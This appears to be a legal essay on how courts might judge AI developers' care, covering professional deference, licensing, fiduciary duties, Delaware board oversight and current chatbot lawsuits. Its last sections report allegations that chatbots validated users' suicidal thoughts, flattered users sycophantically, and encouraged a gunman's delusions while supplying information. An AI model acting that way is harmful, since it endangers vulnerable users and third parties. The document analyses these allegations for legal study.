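Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, argued that this was a mistake. Judges and scholars often define a profession by its degrees, licences and codes of ethics. But medicine had little of this in a settled form when courts first deferred to doctors, and other occupations have acquired all of it without gaining any deference. Choi would defer to an occupation when it meets three conditions:

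1. Its practitioners cannot avoid using judgement, because the science is uncertain.
2. Bad outcomes are endemic, so even competent practitioners sometimes cause serious harm.
3. Society needs the service in spite of those outcomes.

Choi thinks ordinary software meets all three. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi finds AI a closer case, because developers make some choices at the start, collect data and let an algorithm find the pattern, rather than writing the model line by line. This leaves fewer human decisions to examine, and experts may come to agree on how to make many of them.

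**Model choice.** Before training, the sepsis developer must choose the type and size of the network, the formula that scores its errors, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each round of training adjusts the model. With poor settings, a model learns too little or fits its training examples so closely that it fails on new patients. No theory predicts the best settings, and trying them all is impractical, so the first condition holds. Yet the range of sensible choices is fairly narrow. PyTorch, a common toolkit, offered 21 built-in error formulas when Choi wrote, only a few of which suit any one task, and developers can increasingly automate the choice of settings. The second condition also holds, because a competent choice can still produce a model that misses some patients.

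To prepare training data for a sepsis model, somebody has to decide which past patients had sepsis and when it began, and doctors may disagree. But a lot of data work is routine, such as removing duplicate records or converting temperatures to the same units, and developers often outsource it or reuse an existing dataset. Choi expects shared labelling schemes and certified datasets to remove much of the remaining uncertainty. Some harm is still unavoidable, because no dataset covers every kind of patient and hospitals change after the data are collected. Other gaps are easy to find. A developer will notice that its model works badly for women if it compares results for men and women, and there is no reason to defer to a developer that never checked. Engineers' customs also have little bearing on whether privacy or past discrimination should rule out using certain data.

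Developers usually hold back between a fifth and a half of their data and test the finished model on it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients in the test data had sepsis. A model that never raised an alert would be right about the other 980, an accuracy of 98%. A competent developer would therefore also report how many of the 20 the model caught and how many of its alerts were false. Experts can easily agree on a minimum like this, so testing is the part of AI development best suited to a standard of ordinary reasonable care. Choi admits that systems often perform worse in use than in tests, and that models that generate new text or images are harder and more expensive to score. The sepsis developer can look up which patients fell ill, but a chatbot developer has no record of the right answers for most conversations. Testing a chatbot may therefore leave more room for judgement.

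The second condition does little to distinguish these kinds of work from each other, or AI from many other activities. Careful drivers also sometimes kill people, but courts do not let drivers set their own standard of care. The first condition distinguishes them better, and it can hold for one decision in a project but not the next. A developer might deserve deference on its choice of a training setting but not on its failure to count missed patients.

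### Does a billion users make AI a vital service?

The third condition concerns the service as a whole, and in 2024 Choi thought AI did not yet meet it. Most AI services improved on something that already existed, and their absence did not cause the acute hardship that people suffer without doctors or lawyers. Leading researchers were also warning that AI could threaten human existence and calling for a slowdown. Choi doubted that courts should trust a field to govern itself when many of its leaders thought it couldn't.

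Choi therefore recommends strict liability for now, by analogy with early aviation. The American Law Institute's first restatement of tort law classed flying as "ultrahazardous" in 1938. Pilots could not control aircraft as reliably as drivers controlled cars, a crash could do serious harm, and flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel. Courts moved away from strict liability as flying became safer and more established. Choi expects AI to follow the same path. Once AI is part of ordinary life, courts should apply customary care to decisions on which experts cannot agree, and reasonable care where they can agree on a baseline.

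More than a billion people now use AI, so it is common. In the restatement of 1938, the question was whether flying was common *or* essential, and Choi expected the question of liability to reopen once AI became part of everyday life. The argument for strict liability based on AI being new is therefore weaker than it was in 2024. But wider use does not weaken the other two grounds for strict liability. Developers still cannot fully control how their systems behave, and more people are exposed when a widely used system fails.

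Having a billion users also doesn't make a service vital. More people than that drink soft drinks, and no court lets the manufacturers decide how much care they owe. How vital AI is depends on the use. A hospital that uses a model to detect sepsis could switch it off and have nurses check for the signs again, though not once it has cut the staff who know how. A blind person who relies on AI to read letters and street signs might be much worse off without it.

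The customary care standard exists partly to protect necessary services from unfair juries, but jurors seem to treat doctors rather gently. In studies Peters summarises, patients won only about half of the trials that independent medical reviewers thought they should win. When the reviewers considered the patient's case weak, juries disagreed with them 10–20% of the time, less often than reviewers disagree with each other. The cases that reach trial are not a random sample, and jurors who give a doctor the benefit of the doubt might not do the same for a technology company. Still, the research gives courts little reason to assume that developers need protection from juries before any cases have been tried.

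### Licensing the engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Sharma proposes requiring a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products, without waiting for AI engineering to mature into a profession. Engineers would have to train, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical standards that the profession itself would write and update. Tribunals of their peers would investigate complaints and could end the careers of those who fell below a minimum standard of care.

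Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19. Within months, developers produced hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict how the disease would spread. Some went from first design to use in four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none of them fit for real patients, though some were already in use. Sharma argues that engineers would have been more cautious if their livelihoods had been at stake.

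Choi hesitates about AI partly because the field is new and its experts agree on little. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, because its institutions would force engineers to work out common standards. Changing only the standard of care would leave companies in control. A licensed engineer who refused to release an untested model could tell the company that obeying would be malpractice, and engineers from different firms could share what they know about risks.

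The two proposals are partly compatible. Choi asks when courts should defer to experts, and considers licences neither necessary nor sufficient for deference. Sharma mainly wants to change how engineers behave before anyone is hurt. A legislature could license AI engineers while courts continued to judge them by reasonable care. The patient in the sepsis case could then use the licensing body's standards as evidence of what competent engineers do, which would otherwise have to be proved through experts.

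The Covid example gives only limited support to licensing. Experts can agree on basic errors, so ordinary negligence law could in principle have dealt with them too. Researchers made some of the tools, and a licence for commercial products might not have covered those. Engineers may also be less able than doctors to defy an employer. A doctor who leaves a hospital can often practise elsewhere, but only a few companies have the computing power to train the largest models. Sharma recognises that professions can restrict competition, but answers that even their harshest critics accept the need for them where customers can't judge the quality of expert work.

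### Custom set by a few firms

In her 2024 Jotwell review of *AI Malpractice*, Rebecca Crootof uses OpenAI to show how much the choice of standard could matter. In March 2023, OpenAI published an account of harms its model might facilitate and its attempts to reduce them. Under a reasonable-care standard, a jury could find that OpenAI foresaw these harms but took precautions that were too weak, or that it should not have released the model so widely. Under a customary-care standard, OpenAI could answer that it did more than most comparable companies. That standard might require very little, because there are no settled norms for responsible release.

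The small number of leading firms makes this worse. If five companies built almost all of the most capable models and none of them tested for a certain danger, not testing would be the custom. If only one firm did things differently, its method might pass as a respected minority school. An injured person might struggle even to obtain a certificate of merit, because many of the experts work for one of the five. Choi notes that a small field can agree on good practice more easily, but acknowledges the old complaint that professionals protect each other through a "conspiracy of silence".

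Part of Choi's reply is that custom can also set a higher standard than a jury would. Companies and professional bodies have published many AI ethics principles, most of which have no legal force. If courts treated developers as professionals, principles that had become part of normal practice would bind everyone in the field. But this helps only when developers follow their principles. If the whole industry endorsed a safety test but no company ran it, a company accused of skipping it would still have a defence under customary care.

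The developer would have a much weaker defence under section 5 of the American restatement, which looks at what practitioners regard as competent. The industry's own praise for the test would count against the developer. A court could also follow *Bolitho* and reject a custom that makes no sense given its risks and benefits, although English judges rarely do this to doctors. Courts can also discount documents that a profession writes to protect itself. Hall describes a case against the Laboratory Corporation of America in which the court refused to rely on professional guidelines because the people behind them had moved from science into "litigation policy" that served their members.

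Even with these safeguards, injured people depend on experts from within the field, and the safeguards work best when some of those experts are independent of the companies. Medicine has university hospitals and thousands of separate practices, so a patient can usually find a doctor who has no stake in the case. There may be few independent experts on the largest AI models. Until there are more, reasonable care is the safer standard for decisions that affect the public, such as whether to release a model. Jurors would still hear the industry's evidence, but they would not have to follow it.

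Crootof agrees with Choi that strict liability is best for now, and also worries that the three conditions rely on vague words, such as "substantial" uncertainty and "essential" service. A judge, not a jury, chooses the standard, and one early ruling that AI developers are professionals could become a precedent that later courts find hard to abandon. But Choi notes that courts stopped deferring to architects and engineers and began to second-guess expert opinion and apply reasonable care.

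Courts could also choose the standard separately for each kind of decision. As Crootof points out, they already do this in health care, where a pharmacist who accidentally fills a prescription with the wrong drug may face the ordinary standard. A court could likewise apply customary care to the sepsis developer's choice of learning rate and reasonable care to its failure to warn hospitals about the wording of notes.

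## What would a fiduciary duty add?

Suppose the sepsis developer gave no warning about the wording of notes because its sales team feared hospitals would choose a rival product. In a negligence case, this motive would be useful evidence, but the jury would still have to decide whether a careful developer would have given the warning. The motive would matter much more if the developer owed a fiduciary duty, which requires someone entrusted with another person's interests to act with loyalty and care towards that person.

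Loyalty means putting the other person's interests first, and care means being informed and competent in looking after them. A trustee who researches a house thoroughly and then has the trust buy it from her husband may have taken care, but she has been disloyal. An auditor applying only negligence law would examine her research, while one auditing her as a fiduciary would also check who was selling the house.

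### Why a contract isn't enough

Trustees, company directors, lawyers, doctors and investment advisers all owe fiduciary duties in some form. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) give two explanations for these duties. The first is the power these professionals hold over the people they serve. Patients entrust their bodies to surgeons and clients entrust their savings to advisers, usually without the expertise to supervise them. The second comes from the economics of contracts. A client can't list every investment the adviser should avoid, and checking each decision would cost too much. The legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel argue that courts fill such gaps with the terms both sides would have agreed to had they been able to negotiate everything. The adviser gives up chances to profit at the client's expense and charges more in return.

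The choice between these explanations matters when a company asks people to sign the duty away. If the duty only fills gaps in a contract, the company could fill them itself with a clause in its terms of service, but if the duty protects people who depend on the company, a clause that hardly anybody reads shouldn't remove it. Benthall and Shekman take the stricter view, arguing that consent isn't enough for a system that owes its users fiduciary duties, and that designers must try to make sure people consent only to what is good for them. They point out that a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to present choices in ways that win uninformed consent, even if no engineer intended it.

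Courts sometimes find a fiduciary relationship outside the usual occupations, for example when someone cultivates another person's complete trust, claims expertise and gives advice that the person relies on. A company that marketed its chatbot as a personal financial expert might come close to this. The law here is unsettled, and Benthall and Shekman take no position on which AI systems it should cover.

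### How prudence absorbed portfolio theory

Fiduciary law has one of the clearest examples of a standard that changed with science. In Harvard College v. Amory (1830), a Massachusetts court held that trustees should invest as a prudent man would, which meant preferring regular income to speculation. Under this "prudent man rule", a trustee who bought shares in a risky young company could be liable even if the rest of the trust's money was safely invested.

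In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz published the basis of modern portfolio theory, which judges an investment by what it does to the risk and return of everything the investor holds. Suppose a trustee divides a fund equally among *n* shares with the same expected return. The standard deviation of each share's yearly return, a measure of how far it tends to stray from its average, is σ. If the shares move independently, the standard deviation of the whole fund is

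σ / √n

With 25 shares and a σ of 20%, the fund's standard deviation is only 4%, and its expected return is the same as any single share's. Real shares tend to rise and fall together, so the benefit is smaller. If every pair had a correlation of 0.3, the fund's standard deviation would be about 11%, not much more than half that of a single share.

On this view, a risky share can be a prudent part of a portfolio, and a trustee who puts everything into one solid company can be imprudent. American law adopted the theory as the "prudent investor rule", through a restatement of trust law and the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which many states have enacted. The rule kept the trustee's duty to be prudent but changed the conduct that duty required.

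The change took about forty years and needed a restatement and legislation. AI auditors could not wait that long. It also helped that trustees' results can be measured in money. Benthall and Shekman note that the rule treats a beneficiary's interest as the best return for the risk, so a trustee doesn't necessarily have to sell shares a beneficiary objects to on political grounds. A single measure of what people want from a chatbot would be harder to find.

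### Six steps for a fiduciary AI

Benthall and Shekman derive from fiduciary law six groups of questions for designers and auditors of a "fiduciary AI", meaning a system that upholds the duties its operator owes. They don't try the procedure on a real product, but the sepsis model can serve as an example.

The auditor starts with the context, which includes the purpose of the activity, people's roles in it and the norms they follow. In a hospital, the purpose is patients' health, and the norms include confidentiality. An insurer that used the same model to set premiums would be working in a different context.

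The auditor then identifies the principals, the people whose interests the system has to serve. Nurses use the sepsis model and the hospital pays for it, but the principals are the patients. Benthall and Shekman describe a similar medical AI that would serve patients' best interests but follow its operators' instructions more literally. They observe that most AI today is designed mainly to benefit whoever deploys it.

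Next, somebody has to assess what is in the principals' best interests. Designers can study how people behave, ask them what they prefer or measure their well-being. Behaviour may be a poor guide, because people often want a fiduciary precisely because they can't act in their own best interests. Stated preferences change with the wording of the question, and measures of well-being also reflect much that has nothing to do with the service. Sometimes the law specifies what the principals' interests are, as it does for trusts. For sepsis they are fairly easy to identify, since patients want prompt treatment if they are infected and no needless antibiotics if they aren't.

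The fourth step is aggregation, which means combining the interests of different principals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. On a sensitive setting, the model catches 18 of them and raises 180 false alarms. On a stricter setting, it catches 15 and raises 60. The sensitive setting catches three more cases but raises 120 more false alarms. If a nurse takes fifteen minutes to check each alarm, those extra false alarms take thirty hours of nursing away from other patients. No formula can determine whether that is worthwhile, and Benthall and Shekman cite an argument that such choices are always moral ones. Fiduciary law does, however, limit the acceptable reasons for the choice. Under the duty of impartiality, trustees and directors may treat beneficiaries unequally, but not out of favouritism or for their own gain.

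The fifth step is to check loyalty. The general rule is that the system's design must not conflict with the principals' best interests. A hospital could be loyal if it chose the stricter setting to keep nurses with other patients, but it would have a conflict to explain if it did so to cut its wage bill. More specific duties follow from this rule, such as collecting no more data than necessary and disclosing conflicts of interest. If the developer were a fiduciary, its silence for the sake of sales would be a problem at this step.

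Last comes care. Benthall and Shekman are particularly concerned with inductive bias, the assumptions a model falls back on when its data tell it little. In terms of probability,

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the patient has sepsis than if she doesn't. With 20 cases among 1,000 patients, the odds of sepsis before seeing the evidence are 1 to 49. Evidence with a ratio of 49 raises them to even, a 50% chance. But if a patient has a rare blood disorder that hardly appears in the training data, the model may assign the same symptoms a ratio of only 1.5 and report a chance of about 3%. That figure mostly repeats the starting assumption of 2%, though it looks reassuring. Engineers often leave such assumptions at the software's default settings, so a careful auditor would check who chose them and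 why.

The sepsis hospital's original failure falls entirely under this last step. Benthall and Shekman list "distributional shift", where a system receives data unlike the data it was trained on, among the errors that a duty of care may require designers to address. The new note-taking software caused such a shift. Nobody gained from ignoring the drop in alerts, so a duty of loyalty would have added little to the patient's case against the hospital.

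### When a company counts engagement as benefit

A duty of loyalty adds more when a company profits from the harm. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media service, Zmeta, on trial for breach of fiduciary duty because its product is addictive and harmful. Its lawyers argue that the company acted in good faith because engagement, the time and attention people give the service, is a sign of what users want. The court might answer with a "prudent user rule" based on research into addiction and well-being. A prudent user doesn't want to spend as much time as possible on an app, just as a prudent investor doesn't put everything into one company. Under that rule, using engagement as a stand-in for users' best interests would be negligent.

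Suppose Zmeta tests a new feed, and average use rises from 50 to 65 minutes a day. A follow-up survey might show that the share of users who wish they spent less time on the app has risen from 25% to 40%, and that they sleep less, even though the lawyers' theory would treat the extra fifteen minutes as more of something users like. Not running the survey would be a failure of care, because Zmeta would have failed to inform itself. If Zmeta ran the survey, understood the results and released the feed anyway to sell more advertising, it would be well informed but would have failed in its duty of loyalty.

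In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a stockholder made comparable allegations against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The court dismissed the suit on other grounds. Citing press reports of leaked internal documents, the complaint alleged that Meta's researchers had noted that increased Instagram use worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls, and that the company decided not to act because young users were vital to its revenue. The complaint also described a change to Facebook's algorithm that raised engagement but, according to internal memos, made the site "an angrier place". The court assumed the allegations were true for its ruling and did not test them. If they are accurate, Meta had the information that a duty of care would require, and the complaint is about what the company did after it had that information.

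A prudent user rule would have less science behind it than the prudent investor rule, because research on well-being has nothing as settled as portfolio theory. Users also differ more than investors do. Someone confined to bed may benefit from four hours a day online. Benthall and Shekman accept that a single standard can hide such differences. The rule is easier to defend in a weaker form that bars a company from treating engagement as proof of benefit without looking for other evidence.

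The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026), which senators sent to committee in May, would go further by requiring companies to detect and prevent users' emotional dependence on companion chatbots and to put users' psychological well-being ahead of engagement. This approach is rare. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state legislation, had more than eighty entries in May 2026 and classed only one, an earlier North Carolina bill, as a duty of loyalty.

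### Why courts go easy on directors

Benthall and Shekman describe the fiduciary duty of care as stricter than the ordinary standard in negligence. This is true of a professional trustee, who has to know about investing. Nearly the opposite is true of company directors, because of the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors made their decisions in good faith and on an informed basis, and a stockholder who disagrees has to overcome that presumption, which takes more than showing that the decision was wrong.

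Much of this law comes from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Hamermesh and Strine (2017), writing while Strine was the state's chief justice, explain that Delaware law lets directors "take chances, and make mistakes" as long as their interests match those of the stockholders, and that courts look harder when there may be a conflict of interest. This makes sense for stockholders, who can spread their money over many companies and often want directors to take risks that a frightened board would avoid. But people who use a company's product or live near its factory can't spread their risk this way.

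Delaware directors usually aren't liable for ordinary negligence. The stockholder has to show gross negligence, which here means something like recklessness, and a company's charter can remove directors' liability to pay damages even for that. A legislature that made AI developers "fiduciaries" would therefore have to specify which kind of fiduciary it meant. Zmeta's argument from good faith would be weak under a trustee's duty but fairly strong under a director's.

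### What Caremark asks of a board

Charters can't remove liability for disloyalty, and Delaware courts treat some failures of oversight as disloyal. Under the leading case, In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation (1996), directors can be liable if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its reports. Either way, they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), which concerned food safety at an ice cream maker, Delaware's supreme court stressed that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the company's business.

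Stockholders rarely win these cases. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", as *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers reached trial in July 2025, perhaps the first such claim against a public company's directors to do so, according to Yehonatan Shiman's 2026 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*.

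The law's treatment of Boeing shows how much a board can know without being liable. Two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. In 2021 the parties settled for $237.5 million and reforms that included a board committee on aerospace safety. The committee met at least twenty-three times between January 2022 and July 2024. In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back or recorded their removal.

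Stockholders sued again and devoted ninety-five pages of their complaint to warnings in reports the board had received. The judge dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August (Zurn, 2026). To count as a red flag, a warning has to indicate that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster, and it has to resemble what later went wrong. Many of the reports concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, which directors have wide discretion to manage. Others had no clear connection with the missing bolts. Zurn worried that the stockholders' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

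The reports on "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a step, were more awkward for Boeing. In 2023 management reported that stamping errors had held steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet led to meaningful improvement. Zurn concluded that management was working on the problem and the board did not need to intervene. An auditor applying reasonable care might have been less satisfied, because a careful board could have demanded a different plan after two years of extra training and new tools without a result. This is consistent with the ruling, since Zurn had to decide only whether the stockholders could bypass the board and sue on the company's behalf. Zurn also accepted that poor manufacturing appeared to have caused the accident.

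Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by May 2026. If the sepsis hospital were a Delaware company, its directors would be most at risk if they had no way of hearing about dangerous software. They would probably be safe if a manager had told them about the drop in alerts and promised to look into it, even if nothing then happened. A board can also collect reports mainly to protect itself. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) advise directors in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* to check that their reporting systems provide "meaningful oversight", but Caremark gives a court little power to require it.

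### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

In all these cases the directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Jack Balkin, a professor at Yale Law School, has proposed duties owed to users. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), he developed the idea of an "information fiduciary", a business that owes special duties because of its relationship with the people whose information it holds. Balkin and Zittrain compare large digital companies with older fiduciaries. People can hardly do without these companies, the companies collect information that could hurt their customers, and they can watch their customers far more easily than their customers can watch them. Balkin restated the case in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), basing it on users' vulnerability and dependence. Like doctors and lawyers, the companies would owe duties of care,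 confidentiality and loyalty.

The best-known critics are Khan and Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They agree that the platforms do harm and that the law should intervene, but doubt that a fiduciary duty is the right remedy. One of their main objections is that Delaware directors already have duties to shareholders. If restoring the old feed would help Zmeta's users but lose $400 million in advertising, its directors would seem to have conflicting duties to users and shareholders. Khan and Pozen conclude, in a passage quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), that the fiduciary model could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems, and only by undercutting duties to shareholders, the principles of fiduciary law, or both.

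The legal scholar Andrew Tuch, who wrote that defence, calls the conflict illusory. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Tuch points to financial firms, which already owe duties to their clients while their directors owe duties to shareholders. Benthall and Shekman add that directors must always work within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, breaking it would expose the company to fines and lost business, which would hurt shareholders too. Delaware cases support this. In the Boeing ruling, Zurn repeats the established principle that directors may not knowingly make a company break the law, even when doing so would be profitable.

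This answers the legal objection where a legislature has enacted the duty, but it does less where a company has only promised to be loyal. The company's directors may keep that promise if they think it is good for business, but Laster's ruling confirms that they owe their duties to the company's own stockholders unless its charter provides otherwise.

The practical objection is harder to answer. An investment adviser can stop taking commissions on the products it recommends, but a service funded by advertising has a conflict of interest in nearly every design decision. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who favour a duty of loyalty, acknowledge in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) that people's relationship with Facebook or TikTok is quite different from their relationship with a doctor. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 avoids much of the problem by limiting the business itself.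 It requires data intermediaries, which help people control who uses their data, to act in those people's best interests and bars them from using the data for anything except the intermediary service. The same limit on a social network would ban the source of most of its revenue.

A statutory duty to users could also affect what boards have to monitor. The harm an engaging chatbot does to its users is now often a business risk, on which Delaware courts defer to directors. If the law forbade that harm, it would become a legal risk, and a board that knowingly ignored it could face a Caremark claim. But courts treat legal risks strictly because it is usually clear what the law requires of directors, and a duty to act in users' "best interests" is not clear in that way. A specific duty, such as a requirement to have a system for detecting emotional dependence, would be easier to enforce against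 a board.

Khan and Pozen also fear that the model would make people complacent about the platforms' market power and dependence on surveillance. Tuch's reply about financial firms doesn't address this concern, because a company can treat each of its users loyally and still dominate its market.

### People outside the relationship

A fiduciary owes loyalty to particular people, its principals, so the effect of the duty depends heavily on who they are. A lender's AI may serve the lender faithfully while rejecting qualified applicants, who are not its principals. Even when the user is the principal, other people can be harmed. Someone who sends her DNA to a testing service also reveals information about her brother without his consent. Benthall and Shekman recognise that data about one person can affect another, but say that fiduciary law doesn't currently account for this and leave the problem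 for future work.

A duty of loyalty can make things worse for people other than the user. An assistant that puts its user first might help a landlord find legal ways to push out tenants, or it might flood a small business with complaints on behalf of one angry customer. Laws other than the duty of loyalty would still forbid some of this.

The stockholder who sued Meta used portfolio theory to argue that its directors should avoid damaging the wider economy. Prudent investors diversify, he said, so most of Meta's stockholders also own shares in many other companies and lose money when Meta damages the rest of the economy. The complaint mentioned human trafficking on Meta's platforms and false claims about vaccines, which can hurt people who have never used Facebook. Laster compared the argument to the case of a factory that pollutes because the harm falls on its neighbours, and held that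 Delaware directors don't owe duties of this kind. Even if the stockholder had won, directors would have had to consider harm to outsiders, such as trafficked children, only as far as it reduced investors' returns.

The North Carolina bill has a similar gap. It would require the company to detect and report emergencies in which a user tells a chatbot that he intends to hurt someone else, which might save that person's life. But it requires the company to put "the safety and well-being of users" above its other interests and doesn't mention the other person's safety. If that person were hurt, a negligence claim would fit better than a fiduciary one, because a developer's ordinary duty of care can extend to anyone its product foreseeably puts at risk.

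## What are courts asking of AI developers and operators now?

A negligence claim from outside the relationship between developer and user is already before a federal court in Florida. The estate of Tiru Chabba, who died in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists negligence and gross negligence among the estate's claims against OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer.

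How much an auditor can learn about care from a lawsuit depends on how far the case has gone. A complaint contains one side's allegations. A judge who refuses to dismiss it assumes the allegations are true and decides only that they would amount to a valid claim. Most settlements end a case without a finding of fault. A verdict decides who was at fault, but juries rarely give reasons.

| Case | Harm | Stage by early December 2026 |
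|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025; settlement announced in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | Suicides, self-harm and delusions | Allegations; 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco |
| Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation | Mass shooting | Allegations; OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Suits by nine states against OpenAI | False safety claims, harm to users | Allegations |
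| Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic and others | Hacking by AI agents | Allegations, filed in November 2026 |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Fatal crash with Autopilot on | Jury verdict in August 2025 |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Wrong advice about a fare | Tribunal decision in February 2024 |

### A duty that begins with release

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports Conway's reasoning that the companies "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public. The ruling fits Choi's broad view of duty and leaves a jury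 to decide whether the companies breached that duty.

The companies argued that the app was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Conway treated it as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia objected to design choices such as not confirming users' ages, giving the characters human mannerisms and offering no way to exclude indecent content. An auditor can examine choices like these more easily than a single conversation, because someone at the company made each of them and could have chosen differently.

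The companies also argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects users' right to receive the characters' words. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. If a higher court disagreed, families would find it much harder to sue over what a chatbot tells someone.

Garcia also pointed to internal Google reports on the dangers of LaMDA, the model on which she says Character.AI was built. Conway thought that these allegations, if true, could show that Google actually knew the product was defective. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, so no jury decided whether a careful developer would have checked ages or warned parents. They kept most of the settlement's terms private.

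### Which precautions do the families say were missing?

In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families' lawyers told the court in July they expected 50 or more suits, as Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), and the litigation could last for years.

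Some plaintiffs allege that OpenAI failed to act on information it already had. The family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, says the company had collected extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT kept validating them. They also say OpenAI knew that ChatGPT's humanlike manner hid its limits and encouraged people to use it instead of human support, but did not adequately warn users (McGuireWoods, 2025). The father of Mathias Habib, who was 15, says ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. Plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of not testing the safety of ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

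OpenAI has given its fullest public answer in the case of Adam Raine, who died at 16. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used it, and that the chatbot did not cause his death. OpenAI also blames his misuse of the platform, as Kang reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025).

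The hundred messages could help either side. They are evidence that OpenAI had built a safeguard that worked, at least in that it gave the right advice. But they also suggest that the system detected signs of danger a hundred times, much as the sepsis hospital's log recorded the drop in alerts. A jury applying a standard of reasonable care would have to decide what a careful company does after ten or fifty such messages.

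OpenAI could have a person read conversations that suggest a risk of suicide. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Spending ten minutes on each person would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers, and would cost about $520 million a year at $50 an hour. Many users would also object to strangers reading their private conversations. A jury could reasonably find this burden too high and still find OpenAI negligent for leaving out something cheaper, such as a review only after repeated warnings. Ending the conversation automatically costs almost nothing, but it might leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, so experts would have to testify about whether it saves lives.

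The families must also prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that this issue will decide the negligence claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, therefore stresses that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. Raine's history helps OpenAI contest causation but may weaken its defense on breach, because a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be vulnerable.

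Lawyers in four of the first eight cases also argue negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). That argument may be hard to make when the statute isn't closely connected to the harm. Shamblin's family, for example, says in a separate consumer claim that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence. Under the reasoning of Brown v. Shyne, a missing licence would not by itself show negligence.

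In another suit, a Florida pastor says ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A jury could decide whether a careful developer would have made ChatGPT refer someone with his symptoms to a doctor, even though OpenAI could not avoid every medical error.

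### Victims who never used the chatbot

In the Florida State University case, Chabba's estate says ChatGPT had no proper way to pass a dangerous conversation to a human who could have alerted the police. OpenAI answers that it could not have known about the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

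The nearest precedent is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI can argue that it has no such relationship with its users and that Chabba was not a named target. But besides a failure to warn, the estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and gave him information he used. Courts find a duty far more readily when a defendant has added to a danger than when it has only failed to prevent one.

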